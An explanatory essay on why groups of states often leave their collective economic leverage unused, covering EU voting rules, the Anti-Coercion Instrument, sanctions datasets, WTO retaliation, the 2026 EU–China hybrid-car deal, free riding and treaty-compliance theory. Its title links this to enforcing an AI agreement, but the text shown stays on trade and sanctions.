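# Why states often fail to use collective leverage they legally have, and what that means for enforcing an agreement on advanced AI

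## Collective leverage and the steps between having it and using it

The Anti-Coercion Instrument is a European Union law that allows the EU to restrict trade, services and investment when a foreign government uses economic pressure to change a decision of the EU or a member state. It came into force on 27 December 2023, and the EU has never used it. *欧盟新贸易武器剑指中国？* (2026), an October article on the Chinese portal China.com, reported no use up to that point. The Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026), the official summary of the trade ministers' meeting of 30 November, gives no sign of a first use since.

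The EU is a market of about 450 million people, and few governments would want to lose access to it. Yet groups of states quite often have this kind of leverage, pass a law for using it, and then don't use it. Explaining why requires separating three things that tend to be confused: having leverage, having a law for using it, and using it.

Leverage is the ability to influence another state's choices by harming its interests or withholding a benefit. Legal power is the authority, under a state's own law or a treaty, to use that leverage. Willingness is the readiness of whoever holds the legal power to use it in a particular case and accept the consequences. The states that apply pressure are the senders, and the state they pressure is the target. A collective tool is a legal power that several states hold together and can use only by a joint decision or joint action.

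A state can have leverage without the legal power to use it. In 2021 Lithuania allowed Taiwan to open a representative office in Vilnius, and China responded with informal restrictions on Lithuanian trade. The EU had plenty that China wanted, above all its market, but no law written for such a case. Lithuania could not impose its own tariffs because the EU sets trade policy for its members. According to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*, this episode was the immediate trigger for the new anti-coercion law.

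States can also keep the legal power to impose sanctions after their leverage has shrunk. EU governments may add sanctions on Russia as often as they can agree to, but by September 2026 they were running short of easy targets, as Miriam Saenz de Tejada reported in Euractiv's *Les sanctions de l'UE contre la Russie à court de cibles faciles*. Earlier rounds had already dealt with oil, gas, raw materials, finance and export controls, and a state cannot threaten to stop trade that has already stopped. Li and Rong (2026), in *EU should think twice before weaponising its market against China*, argue that market size is not the same as coercive leverage, and that the EU depends on China more than its policymakers think. The extent of that dependence is debatable, but the distinction is sound, because a threat to cut off trade has little force if the sender would suffer as much as the target.

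In another case, only the willingness to act is missing. Some banks in China help Russia get around EU sanctions. The EU has the authority to restrict these banks and could threaten their business with Europe. Philipp Lausberg of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, told Euractiv that targeting Chinese banks would be a bigger step than most of the remaining options, but that it could create tension with Beijing just when the EU wants to expand trade with China.

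### Trade defence, sanctions and export controls

Trade defence covers the duties and import limits a government uses to protect its producers. Anti-dumping duties apply when foreign firms sell abroad for less than they charge at home, and anti-subsidy duties apply when a foreign government has paid part of the cost. Safeguards are temporary limits on a sudden surge of imports, whether or not anyone behaved unfairly. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) explain in *Europe needs new trade tools* that a safeguard normally has to cover every exporting country alike and expires after at most eight years, which is why the EU's steel safeguard ended on 30 June 2026. Trade defence also includes countermeasures, such as those under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which respond to an act of a government rather than the pricing of a firm. In the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates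 and drafts the measure, and a committee of officials from the member states then votes on it. The committee can stop an anti-dumping duty only if a large majority opposes it, whereas a countermeasure against coercion needs a large majority in favour. The EU uses its duties regularly. Law360's *EU Continues Above-Average Pace Probing Trade Practices* reports that the number of new anti-dumping and anti-subsidy investigations was above the historic average in 2025, as it was the year before.

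Sanctions are restrictions that states impose for reasons of foreign policy or security. They include asset freezes, travel bans, bans on trade in particular goods and exclusion from banking services. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members uses its veto. A single state can impose them under its own law, as the United States often does. In the EU, the 27 national governments decide in the Council and must agree unanimously. Once they have agreed, a qualified majority is enough to turn the economic parts into EU law.

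Export controls require firms to get a licence before they sell certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, usually because the buyer could put them to military use. Often there is no joint vote on these licences. The EU has a common list of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but each member state's authorities grant or refuse the licences. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate such lists, works by consensus and also leaves licensing to national governments. The Dutch government, for example, decides whether ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, may ship a controlled machine to a customer in China. A coalition on export controls is therefore a set of parallel national decisions, and it lasts only as long as each government with a comparable supplier keeps refusing.

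Whether a measure counts as an export control or a sanction depends partly on its legal form. The EU's bans on selling technology to Russia work like export controls, but the EU adopted them as sanctions, so they needed unanimity.

### Four voting rules

Under unanimity, one vote against blocks a decision. The Council of the EU's *Unanimity* lists foreign policy, new EU members and the EU's finances among the matters that governments consider too sensitive for a majority vote. Abstaining does not block a decision. Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020) even lets a government abstain formally, which means it does not have to apply the decision but accepts that the decision commits the Union and must not obstruct it. However, the decision fails if the governments that formally abstain represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third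 of the EU's population.

A qualified majority requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. This rule applies to about 80% of EU legislation, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. An abstention counts as a vote against, so a government that abstains to avoid taking sides in effect opposes the proposal.

Under the same rule, a blocking minority consists of at least four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population. The minimum of four is meant to restrain the large states. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, but a measure still passes if only those three vote against it. The requirement of 15 states also restrains the large ones, since any 13 states can stop a measure by number alone, and the 13 smallest have roughly a tenth of the population.

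With a reverse majority, the burden shifts. A proposed measure takes effect unless a majority votes against it. For EU anti-dumping duties the majority in question is a qualified one, so opponents need 15 states with 65% of the population to be sure of stopping the Commission. (Snapback clauses, under which suspended sanctions return unless a vote keeps them suspended, rest on a similar idea.)

The choice of voting rule matters most when governments are lukewarm. The table applies three of the rules to the same invented votes, assuming all abstentions are ordinary.

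| Votes of the 27 member states | Unanimity | Qualified majority | Reverse qualified majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 for, 1 against | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 12 for, 15 abstain | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 10 for, 12 against, 5 abstain | Fails | Fails | Passes |

In the second row, a measure passes under unanimity, supposedly the strictest rule, but would fail under a qualified majority. Under unanimity, one determined opponent can block a measure, but a measure that no government much likes can still pass if none is willing to fight it. A qualified majority can overcome a lone opponent, but it requires at least 15 governments to openly back the measure, and they may be reluctant to do so if the target could hold it against them later.

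Abstention of this sort is common enough in EU committees that the European Commission complained about it when it proposed changes to the committee rules in 2017. It cited cases in which no qualified majority emerged because some member states abstained or did not attend. In many such cases the Commission can go ahead anyway, and then it bears the responsibility that the governments avoided. Under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, however, it cannot adopt countermeasures if the committee reaches no opinion.

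Zurstrassen and Schaupp claim that the constraint on using the instrument is political rather than technical. They are probably right that the EU has the legal means. But how much political will a tool requires depends on its voting rule, so the two kinds of constraint are hard to separate. Because the voting rules differ, the same 27 governments, with the same doubts, will impose an anti-dumping duty but fail to impose a countermeasure.

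### From a breach to effective pressure

Roughly seven steps lie between a breach and any real pressure on the state responsible. Voting is only one of them, and collective leverage can fail at any step.

Someone first has to detect the breach and show who is behind it. China's restrictions on Lithuania were informal, so there was no published order to point to. The EU has since written its law with this in mind. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), the legal text of the Anti-Coercion Instrument, applies to any "action or omission" attributable to a foreign state. This wording covers informal measures, but someone still has to prove that they happened and that a state was responsible.

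The next step is the finding, the formal decision that a breach or an act of coercion has taken place. In an anti-dumping case, officials reach it largely by arithmetic, comparing prices and measuring the harm to European producers. Whether a trade restriction amounts to coercion depends on its severity and motive, which reasonable governments can judge differently. Findings also take time. Under the current rules the Commission generally has to complete an investigation before it can act against unfair imports, and it plans to propose a way round this on 9 December 2026. According to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026), a Danish news report, the new instrument would be an emergency brake that limits access to the EU market before the investigation is over. France and Germany had asked for a rapid-response measure in October, and the Atlantic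 Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026) treats their request as a possible change of course. Even so, Zurstrassen and Schaupp warn that new instruments may not be ready until well into 2027.

The third step is the vote on the measures, which is often separate from the vote on the finding. The senders must choose which goods, firms or people to target, and every choice moves the cost from one sender to another. An EU ambassador has suggested adopting sanctions on Russia in smaller packages to make the bargaining simpler. Lausberg told Euractiv that this made sense but that more packages could also mean more opportunities for a veto.

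After the vote, customs officers, banks and licensing offices in each sanctioning state have to apply the measures. This work is dull and easy to neglect. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued in September 2026 that the EU could put more pressure on Russia without new sanctions by enforcing the existing ones better.

The fifth step is to absorb the target's retaliation. If the senders withdraw their measures at the first sign of pain, the target learns that retaliation works. Retaliation rarely falls on all senders equally, so they may need some form of compensation to stay together. The Commission has announced a solidarity mechanism for member states that face coercion or trade retaliation. In *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a November 2026 paper from the Global Trade Policy Observatory, Lukas Schaupp expects the mechanism to appear in December.

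Circumvention, which comes sixth, is getting round a restriction through third countries, front companies or other suppliers. A *Financial Times* investigation found that one network, the A7 group, had moved about $6.9 billion into Russia despite the sanctions. As with the Chinese banks, stopping such flows usually means putting pressure on firms in countries that never agreed to the restrictions, which invites further retaliation from a different government.

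Finally, the states that impose the measures have to keep them in place. EU sanctions on Russia expire unless the governments renew them, and each renewal gives every government a chance to demand something in return for its agreement. In September 2026 the member states agreed to lengthen the renewal period for sanctions on people close to the Kremlin, and in exchange they took two oligarchs, Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman, off the list. France led the effort, with support from Slovakia and Luxembourg and firm opposition from Latvia. Euractiv linked the French request to the release of two French citizens from prison in Azerbaijan, one of whom received a pardon within hours of the deal. Making this bargain may have been reasonable, because a longer renewal period leaves fewer occasions for others like it.

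If each of the seven steps succeeded nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. These numbers are only illustrative, and the steps are certainly not independent, because governments look ahead. A minister who expects retaliation at the fifth step has a reason to vote against the finding at the second, and one who expects circumvention at the sixth may see no point in going through with the fifth. GTPO's Schaupp sees this happening with the Anti-Coercion Instrument, where worries about retaliation enter the procedure before any countermeasure is under discussion. Targets can look ahead as well. Euronews' *China threatens retaliation as EU mulls trade "kill-switch"* (2026) reported that in early November 2026 China was already threatening to retaliate against the emergency brake, a month before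 the Commission planned to propose it.

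## Telling a tool that failed from a threat that worked

A target that expects punishment may give way before anyone imposes it. The EU has never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument, perhaps because EU governments are unwilling to, or perhaps because foreign governments take it seriously enough to avoid triggering it. The Commission has always presented the law mainly as a deterrent, so the lack of use does not by itself show that the law has failed.

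### The selection effect

Suppose a sender threatens to cut off some trade unless the target changes a policy. If the target would rather change the policy than lose the trade, it does best to give way at once, since holding out means bearing the sanctions and then conceding anyway. If it would rather lose the trade, it will hold out, and a sender that knows this has little reason to make the threat, because sanctions would reduce its own trade too. If both governments knew each other's preferences and could compromise on any issue, the sender would either make no threat or get its way, and would never impose sanctions.

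Governments do impose sanctions, so threats must sometimes fail. The target may doubt that the sender means it, and the sender cannot easily prove that it does, since a bluffing government would make the same speeches. The issue may not allow a compromise. Or both sides may expect more disputes and fear that giving way now will weaken them later. In each case, sanctions begin only after the threat has failed. The sanctions that researchers can count therefore mostly follow failed threats, and the count leaves out cases where the threat alone was enough. Political scientists call this distortion a selection effect.

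Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) argued that most research on sanctions was misleading because it overlooked threats that worked without being carried out. The standard dataset, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott, put the success rate of sanctions at 34% between 1900 and 1990. Robert Pape, a sceptic of sanctions, reassessed their data and counted only 5% of cases as successes. But only five of the dataset's 116 cases had ended at the threat stage. Such cases are hard to find because a government that has yielded to a threat doesn't want its voters or rivals to know, and a sender may keep quiet to spare an ally or to hide that it backed down.

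Drezner therefore studied US sanctions over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules. The legal procedure for these sanctions includes an explicit public threat, so even threats that ended quietly left a record. He combined three existing collections of such cases, 195 cases in all. A case generally counted as a success only if the target changed its rules or conduct and kept to the change.

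| Aim of the US pressure | Successes when the US only threatened | Successes when it imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower trade barriers | 40 of 71 (56%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Labour standards | 15 of 26 (58%) | 0 of 7 |
| Environmental protection | 35 of 38 (92%) | 20 of 38 (53%) |
| All cases | 90 of 135 (67%) | 25 of 60 (42%) |

The difference in the trade cases narrowly misses statistical significance at the 10% level, while the other two differences are significant at the 1% level. Some of the environmental successes counted under "imposed" are late successes of the threat, because many targets gave way within days, once they saw that Washington was not bluffing. Anyone who studied only the imposed sanctions would have found 25 successes and missed the other 90.

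Each of these cases involves one powerful sender acting under its own statutes, with no committee of 27 governments that could block it. Drezner also pointed out in a footnote that the bias may run the other way, because a sender may consider sanctions but never threaten them if it expects them to fail. Those failures are just as hard to see as threats that worked quietly. This is a serious problem for collective tools, because a proposal without enough votes is often dropped before anyone announces it.

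### What the larger datasets show

Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi's (2014) *Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* covers a much wider range of cases. Its dataset, TIES, holds 1,412 cases from around the world. The sender imposed sanctions in 845 of them, and in the other 567 it only threatened to. A threat counted if someone in the sender's government merely raised the possibility of sanctions and identified the offending behaviour. Nearly half the cases are pure trade disputes.

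The success rate of sanctions in TIES depends heavily on the definition of success. Counting only cases where the target gave way, at least in part, gives 384 successes, which is 27% of all cases or 38% of the 1,024 with a known outcome. Adding negotiated settlements, in which the sender usually gives something up as well, raises the total to 576, or 41% and 56%. A third measure, which compares the coders' scores for how far each side got what it wanted, gives 454 successes.

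Of the 576 successes under the looser definition, 262 came before any sanction was imposed. If unknown outcomes count as failures, threats alone succeeded in about 46% of cases and imposed sanctions in about 37%. Threats succeeded more often, as Drezner's argument predicts, but the difference is much smaller than in his American cases.

For collective tools, the EUSANCT dataset is more useful. It covers threats and sanctions by the EU, the United States and the UN from 1989 to 2015, except in disputes with purely economic aims. *Post-Cold War sanctioning by the EU, the UN, and the US* (Weber and Schneider, 2022) describes a version with 326 cases. Weber's doctoral thesis, *The Imposition and Effectiveness of Sanctions* (2019), uses a version with 325, of which 209 led to sanctions and 116 stopped at a threat. In the thesis, a case is a success if the target gave way at least in part, but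 a negotiated settlement does not count.

The EU has done better than the United States with sanctions it imposed, but worse with sanctions it only threatened. Almost two-thirds of the EU's 81 imposed sanctions at least partly achieved their goals, compared with 41% for the United States, according to the University of Konstanz's *European Union sanctions take effect*. In Weber's statistical model of 226 cases, EU involvement in a threat cut the odds of success by about nine-tenths, while the estimated effect of US involvement was much smaller and not statistically significant.

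Weber, who wrote this part of the thesis with Gerald Schneider, attributes both results to credibility. An American president can act alone and suffers politically at home for making a threat and then dropping it. Targets inclined to yield therefore do so early, and the US ends up sanctioning the stubborn ones. In 2012, a US threat was enough to make Kenya cancel a deal to import Iranian oil. The EU needs unanimity, and its governments can blame the Council when nothing happens, so a target can wait to see whether sanctions follow. In 2002, the European Parliament called for trade sanctions on Israel and the Council discussed restrictive measures, but none followed.

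On this account, the EU's good record with imposed sanctions is partly a result of its weak threats. The EU may also agree only on targets that are easy to pressure. Weber found that the more the large member states differed in their economic ties to a target, the less likely and milder EU sanctions were, which fits either explanation. Neither explanation gives much support to the idea that the EU's unused foreign-policy tools are working as threats. Trade disputes, which EUSANCT does not cover, may be different because the EU can often act on them under easier voting rules.

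Researchers know less about why threats succeed than about whether they do. If targets weigh a sender's resolve, threats should work better when sanctions would cost the sender little and when the sender cares a lot about the issue. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, tested these and similar predictions on the TIES cases and found no support for them. They suspect that many episodes are closer to routine law enforcement than to bargaining. However, Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, found that threats succeed far more often when the target expects a high economic cost. Threats also did better relative to imposed sanctions when the sender was a democracy and the two states had close diplomatic ties. Leverage therefore appears to matter, but a target that changes course after a threat may have had other reasons.

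### Retaliation rights at the World Trade Organization

If a government loses a World Trade Organization (WTO) case and does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs up to the value of the harm. The other members can refuse only by consensus, which would have to include the winner. This makes the WTO a useful test, because a blocked vote cannot explain why a government with permission does not retaliate.

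Governments have obtained this permission in only a few disputes since the WTO was founded in 1995, and they have often not used it. The exact share that went unused depends on whether one counts disputes or winning governments, since eight governments sought permission over a single US law on anti-dumping revenue.

A hopeful explanation for unused leverage is that the threat alone was enough. In December 2015 WTO arbitrators allowed Canada and Mexico to retaliate by about $1 billion a year over American meat-labelling rules. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within two weeks, and neither country had to raise a tariff. By contrast, the United States did retaliate in 1999, with 100% duties on about $117 million a year of European goods, because the EU would not lift its ban on hormone-treated beef. The ban is still in place, and the two sides eventually settled for a larger EU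 quota for hormone-free beef.

The other reading is that many states that win the right to retaliate cannot use it without harming themselves. Ecuador got permission in 2000 to retaliate against the EU over bananas, but it bought too little from Europe for tariffs to hurt the EU much, and raising them would have raised prices for Ecuadorians. The WTO also let it suspend protection for European intellectual property, but it never did. Antigua and Barbuda obtained a similar right against the United States in 2013 over online gambling. It has not used that right, and the American restrictions remain.

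Both readings are right about some cases, and the size of the winner's market explains much of the difference. Brazil falls somewhere in between. It won the right to retaliate over US cotton subsidies in 2009 and published a list of goods to target in 2010. The United States then agreed to pay about $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton growers in exchange for Brazil not retaliating. American cotton farmers kept their subsidies for the time being, so the threat worked as a way to get compensation but mostly failed to enforce the rule.

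### Four kinds of non-use

A tool may go unused because it is unnecessary, not worth using, blocked or unworkable. Four kinds of evidence help to tell these cases apart: whether the senders stated a demand, whether they had a credible procedure for acting on it, whether the target changed its conduct, and whether there is a record of a split among the senders.

| Kind of non-use | Stated demand | Credible procedure | Target's conduct | Recorded split |
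|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed | Yes, and clear enough for the target to meet | Yes, ideally with a date or a draft measure | Changes after the threat and before any measure | Small, or settled before the target moves |
| Not worth it | Weak or soon dropped | Available, but nobody starts it | Unchanged | Little, since most senders prefer to let the matter go |
| Blocked | Yes, from some senders | Stalls, or never starts for want of votes | Unchanged | Yes |
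| Not workable | Yes | Available, and the senders could agree to use it | Unchanged, often because the target can do without them | Little, and mostly about whether the measure would hurt |

Retaliation was not worthwhile for Canada or Brazil. Each won permission from the WTO to retaliate over the other's subsidies to aircraft makers, and neither did, presumably because a round of tariffs would have cost both countries more than they gained. Ecuador also had permission to retaliate, but for Ecuador retaliation was closer to unworkable.

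The recorded split is the weakest of the four tests. As Weber notes, the Council does not disclose vetoes, so outsiders depend on leaks and on what ministers choose to say. If the Commission counts the votes in advance and drops the idea, there may be no split to record. A missing record of disagreement is therefore poor evidence that the senders agreed. The target's conduct is easier to see, but its cause may not be. For example, the United States dropped its January 2026 tariff threat over Greenland before the EU had used any of its tools, but this alone does not show whether the Anti-Coercion Instrument played a part.

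### The hybrid-car deal of 9 October 2026

The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, announced in Beijing on 9 October 2026 that China would "moderate" its exports of hybrid cars to the EU, including plug-in hybrids. Chinese hybrids had been selling fast, partly because they were exempt from the extra duties that the EU had put on Chinese electric cars. The cap starts at 350,000 cars a year and rises by 6% annually, according to Williams in *China Agrees To Limit Hybrid Imports To EU To 350,000 Annually*. Šefčovič said this was the first time that China had agreed to hold back exports without a phase of trade tensions beforehand (China Economic Review, *China agrees to half EU hybrid car exports*, 2026). But the two sides had spent two years restricting each other's cars, brandy, pork and dairy products, so his description understates the earlier tensions.

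The EU had made a demand, but a broad one. In June, Šefčovič and the Chinese commerce minister, Wang Wentao, had agreed to produce concrete results by October. On 27 August, von der Leyen warned that the EU must be ready to make full use of its instruments if dialogue was not enough, according to Euractiv's *La Chine doit tenir ses engagements commerciaux, sinon l'UE ripostera*. Publicly, she asked for a better trade balance rather than fewer hybrids.

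The credible procedure was more likely a safeguard than the Anti-Coercion Instrument. In August France wanted tougher measures, including that instrument, while Germany warned of retaliation. *China, EU hybrid auto trade deal secures export growth* (Ma and Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a trade official who used the rules for safeguard investigations to explain the numbers. The two sides also agreed that no measure would single out Chinese products and that China's quota would be no lower than any other country's. Such terms make most sense if the EU was planning limits on hybrids from everywhere. Beijing had reason to take this seriously, since by von der Leyen's count the Commission had opened more than 30 trade-defence investigations the year before, nearly three times the historic average.

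The timing suggests that pressure mattered. In July, China's commerce ministry published a 37-page paper rejecting complaints about excess capacity, and Barkin (2026), in *Hybrid Peace?*, saw no public sign that China softened its position between then and the October meeting. By the time of the meeting, the senders were less divided, and France and Germany had jointly asked for tougher trade tools.

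Whether China made a concession depends on which of two accurate comparisons is used. EU officials compared the deal with the 800,000 hybrids they expected in 2026 and spoke of a cut to roughly 400,000, according to Gasgoo's *Hybrid exports "halved", how will Chinese automakers navigate the road to Europe?* (2026). Ma and Tao compare it with actual imports of 302,000 in 2025, up from 107,000 in 2024, and conclude that China has secured room to grow. A cap that starts at 350,000 and grows by 6% a year admits about 1.5 million cars over four years, about 1.7 million fewer than if imports held steady at 800,000 a year. Šefčovič's figure of "several million" holds only if imports would have kept rising past 800,000 a year.

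China also received something in return. AsiaOne's *China, EU strike deal to halve Chinese hybrid exports* (2026) reported that the two sides would keep discussing minimum-price commitments as an alternative to the duties on electric cars. The EU gained lower Chinese duties on some €4 billion of its exports and a promise of smoother licensing for rare earths. The licensing promise partly relieved pressure that China itself had applied. In the TIES dataset's terms, this looks like a negotiated settlement at the threat stage, which counts as a success only under the looser definition. By Drezner's standard it would not yet be a success, because China still has to carry out the deal.

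Zurstrassen and Schaupp see the deal as proof of what dialogue can achieve when backed by credible leverage. They are probably right about hybrids, and the case belongs, at least provisionally, under "not needed". But it is evidence for the EU's ordinary trade defence, which governments expect the Commission to use, not for the Anti-Coercion Instrument. Eyal (2026), in *China agrees to cut exports of hybrid cars to Europe*, doubts that such voluntary arrangements will measurably reduce China's trade surplus. Import figures for 2027 will be the first test, but they may make the deal look more effective than it is, because hybrids that Chinese firms build inside the EU do not count towards the cap.

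## Why each state would rather others did the punishing

The European Commission applied the pressure behind the hybrid-car deal, so no government had to volunteer to do it. Sanctions and export controls usually depend on governments volunteering, and few do, even when every state wants the rule-breaker to stop.

Punishing a rule-breaker is a public good, meaning states benefit whether or not they take part. If pressure from other EU countries had made China lift its restrictions on Lithuania, every small country with dealings in Taiwan would have been a little safer, including those that had kept quiet. The countries that applied the pressure would have lost trade and risked the same treatment.

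A state can free ride by breaking a rule while others keep it, or by keeping the rule but leaving others to punish those who break it. The second kind, called second-order free riding, is harder to condemn because the state has done nothing forbidden. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that punishment usually hurts the states that carry it out, and that heavier punishments hurt them more. Governments therefore most want others to punish large breaches, which need the heaviest response.

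### When joining pays

A government that weighs only its own costs and benefits will join a group of senders if

p × b > c + r

Here p is the chance that a state's joining decides the outcome, b is its gain if the breach ends, c is its own trade loss and r is the retaliation it expects. The gain counts only in proportion to p because the state gets b anyway if the others succeed without it, and gets nothing if they fail even with its help. If it joins, it bears c and r whatever the outcome. For a small economy, p is often close to zero. A large economy is more likely to decide the outcome, but it also tends to trade more with the target, so it has more to lose.

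Suppose ten states would each gain 2 if a breach ended. Ending it takes six participants, each of which would lose 3 through reduced trade and retaliation. If six join, the ten states together gain 20 and lose 18, so the punishment is worthwhile for the group. But no state will join, because even if it knows that five others have joined and its participation would end the breach, it would lose 3 to gain 2.

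| Arrangement | Each participant | Each non-participant | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody joins | – | 0 | 0 |
| Six join and bear their own costs | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| All ten join and bear their own costs | −1 | – | −10 |
| Six join and all ten split the cost | +0.2 | +0.2 | +2 |

A binding vote does not solve this by itself. If the vote obliges all ten to take part, together they lose 30 to gain 20, so each should vote against it. If it obliges only six, those six have a reason to vote against it, and they are a majority.

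Splitting the cost equally among all ten states solves this problem. Each state's share of the total of 18 is 1.8, which leaves it 0.2 ahead. The four states that stay out each pay 1.8, and each participant receives 1.2 towards its loss of 3. But if one state refuses to pay, the other nine pay 2 each and only break even, and if two refuse, the remaining eight lose by going ahead.

Paying into the common fund is itself a public good, so each state again has an incentive to leave it to others. Barrett describes a similar problem in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Payments from rich countries made taking part attractive to poor ones, but the difficulty was then getting the rich countries to pay. The EU's planned solidarity mechanism would face the same problem, and research by Lisa Martin and by Drezner on sanctions coalitions is partly about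 how the states imposing sanctions overcome it.

Lowering the cost of punishment may not persuade a state to join if it is unsure what the others will do. If joining cost only 1.5, a state that was certain of being decisive would join. But if it thinks each of the other nine is as likely to join as not, the chance that exactly five of them join, leaving it as the sixth, is about 25%. Its expected gain from joining is then only about 0.5, which is less than the cost. However likely it thinks the others are to join, that chance never exceeds about 26%, as long as it assigns each of them the same probability and treats their choices as independent.

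A state can avoid this uncertainty by promising to act if enough others do. Such an offer works only if the others would gain from accepting it. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax on condition that the other rich countries adopted one too, and dropped it when they declined (Barrett, 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). Before the Kyoto climate talks of 1997, Europe offered to cut its emissions by 15% if other rich countries did the same, but it eventually settled for 8%.

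### Repeated breaches and the temptation to forgive

States deal with each other for decades, so a government that skips one round of sanctions may suffer for it later. Suppose skipping saves it 1 today but loses it 0.2 in every later round, because the other states stop cooperating with it. Whether it joins then depends on its discount factor, δ, the value today of receiving 1 in the next round. The later losses are worth 0.2 × δ/(1 − δ) today. Joining is worthwhile only if this is at least 1, which requires δ to be at least 5/6, or about 0.83.

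With one round a year, a discount factor of 0.83 means a discount rate of about 20% a year, and most governments are probably more patient than that. But serious breaches do not happen every year. If they came five years apart, a government with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 would have a factor of only 0.77 between rounds, which is below 0.83, so it would skip punishing. The cost-sharing scheme in the ten-state example is even harder to sustain. It needs a discount factor of at least 0.9, because a state that skips its share saves 1.8 if the others cover for it and risks only 0.2 per round.

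These thresholds assume that the other states will punish a state that skips. Suppose they have threatened to end the arrangement if anyone does. Once a state has skipped, the other nine would also lose 0.2 a round by carrying out the threat. All ten would do better to forgive and carry on, and a state that expects forgiveness has little reason to fear the threat. Game theorists call this renegotiation, and it also applies to the original rule-breaker. Sanctions hurt both sides, so after a breach both may prefer a settlement that lets the offender off lightly.

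Two states can avoid this problem if the offender makes amends for a while on terms that leave the injured state better off than before, because the injured state then wants to see the punishment through. Barrett reports in the article on the commons that with three or more states, full cooperation may be impossible if the parties can renegotiate. He adds that cooperation is often hardest to sustain where it would bring the largest gains, because those cases call for stiff penalties.

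The Kyoto Protocol went through something close to renegotiation before it took effect. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by land and forests as a condition of ratifying. The other parties agreed, presumably because they preferred a weaker treaty to none. Canada's emissions in 2005 were still 30% above its target. The penalty for missing a target was a tougher target in the next period, which the offender would help to negotiate. In 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving the treaty.

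### Whether states need punishing at all

The difficulty of organising punishment would matter little if states seldom needed punishing, and *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues roughly that they seldom do. Chayes and Chayes thought it impossible to measure how well states keep their treaties, so they proposed starting from the assumption that states usually mean to comply. Their reasons were that governments bargain for terms they can accept, officials follow the resulting rules out of routine, and most states feel some obligation to keep their word.

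On this view, few breaches are deliberate. Most come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help, which sanctions would not have provided.

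Chayes and Chayes also thought that scholars overestimated free riding, because a state that gains more from a treaty than it gives up will comply even if some others cheat. This is true of such states, but there may not be any. In the ten-state example, no state gains nearly enough to bear the burden for the rest.

They expected persuasion to secure most of the compliance that others expect from sanctions. Governments press a suspected offender to explain itself and rebut its excuses one by one, until it must either comply or openly break its word. One of their examples is a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, and this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet Union called it a space-tracking station, but after years of argument it admitted the breach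 and agreed to remove the radar. But Washington had also made progress on future arms agreements depend on the dispute, so embarrassment was not the Soviet government's only concern.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties but thought this proved little. States choose which treaties to sign and avoid promises they expect to break, so a good record may mean only that the promises were easy. The paper defined a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow treaty leaves little to gain from cheating, so it needs little enforcement.

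They illustrated the point with two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without a treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% will hold if each country can answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. At their discount factor of 0.95, the deepest cut the two countries can sustain is about 37%, even with permanent punishment. The true limit is probably lower, because the two countries would be tempted to renegotiate a permanent punishment.

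Treaties mostly support them. SALT II, the US–Soviet arms agreement of 1979, would have allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%, much as both sides already planned. Trade rules are a better test because they became stricter over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. When governments agreed to much deeper commitments and created the WTO, they also made approval of retaliation almost automatic.

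Downs and colleagues have a harder time explaining the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which made deep cuts without formal penalties. They suggest that the cuts may look deeper than they were because they are being compared with a Soviet system that no longer exists. That fits the intermediate-range treaty less well, since the two governments signed it in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union ended. A simpler explanation is that each side could answer cheating by rebuilding its own missiles without anyone else's help.

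Both camps cite oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and captains widely ignored it because nobody could see them. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, so that the water never mixed with oil, and compliance was nearly perfect. Chayes and Chayes take this to show the value of a rule that inspectors can easily check. Downs and colleagues reply that port authorities could also detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day.

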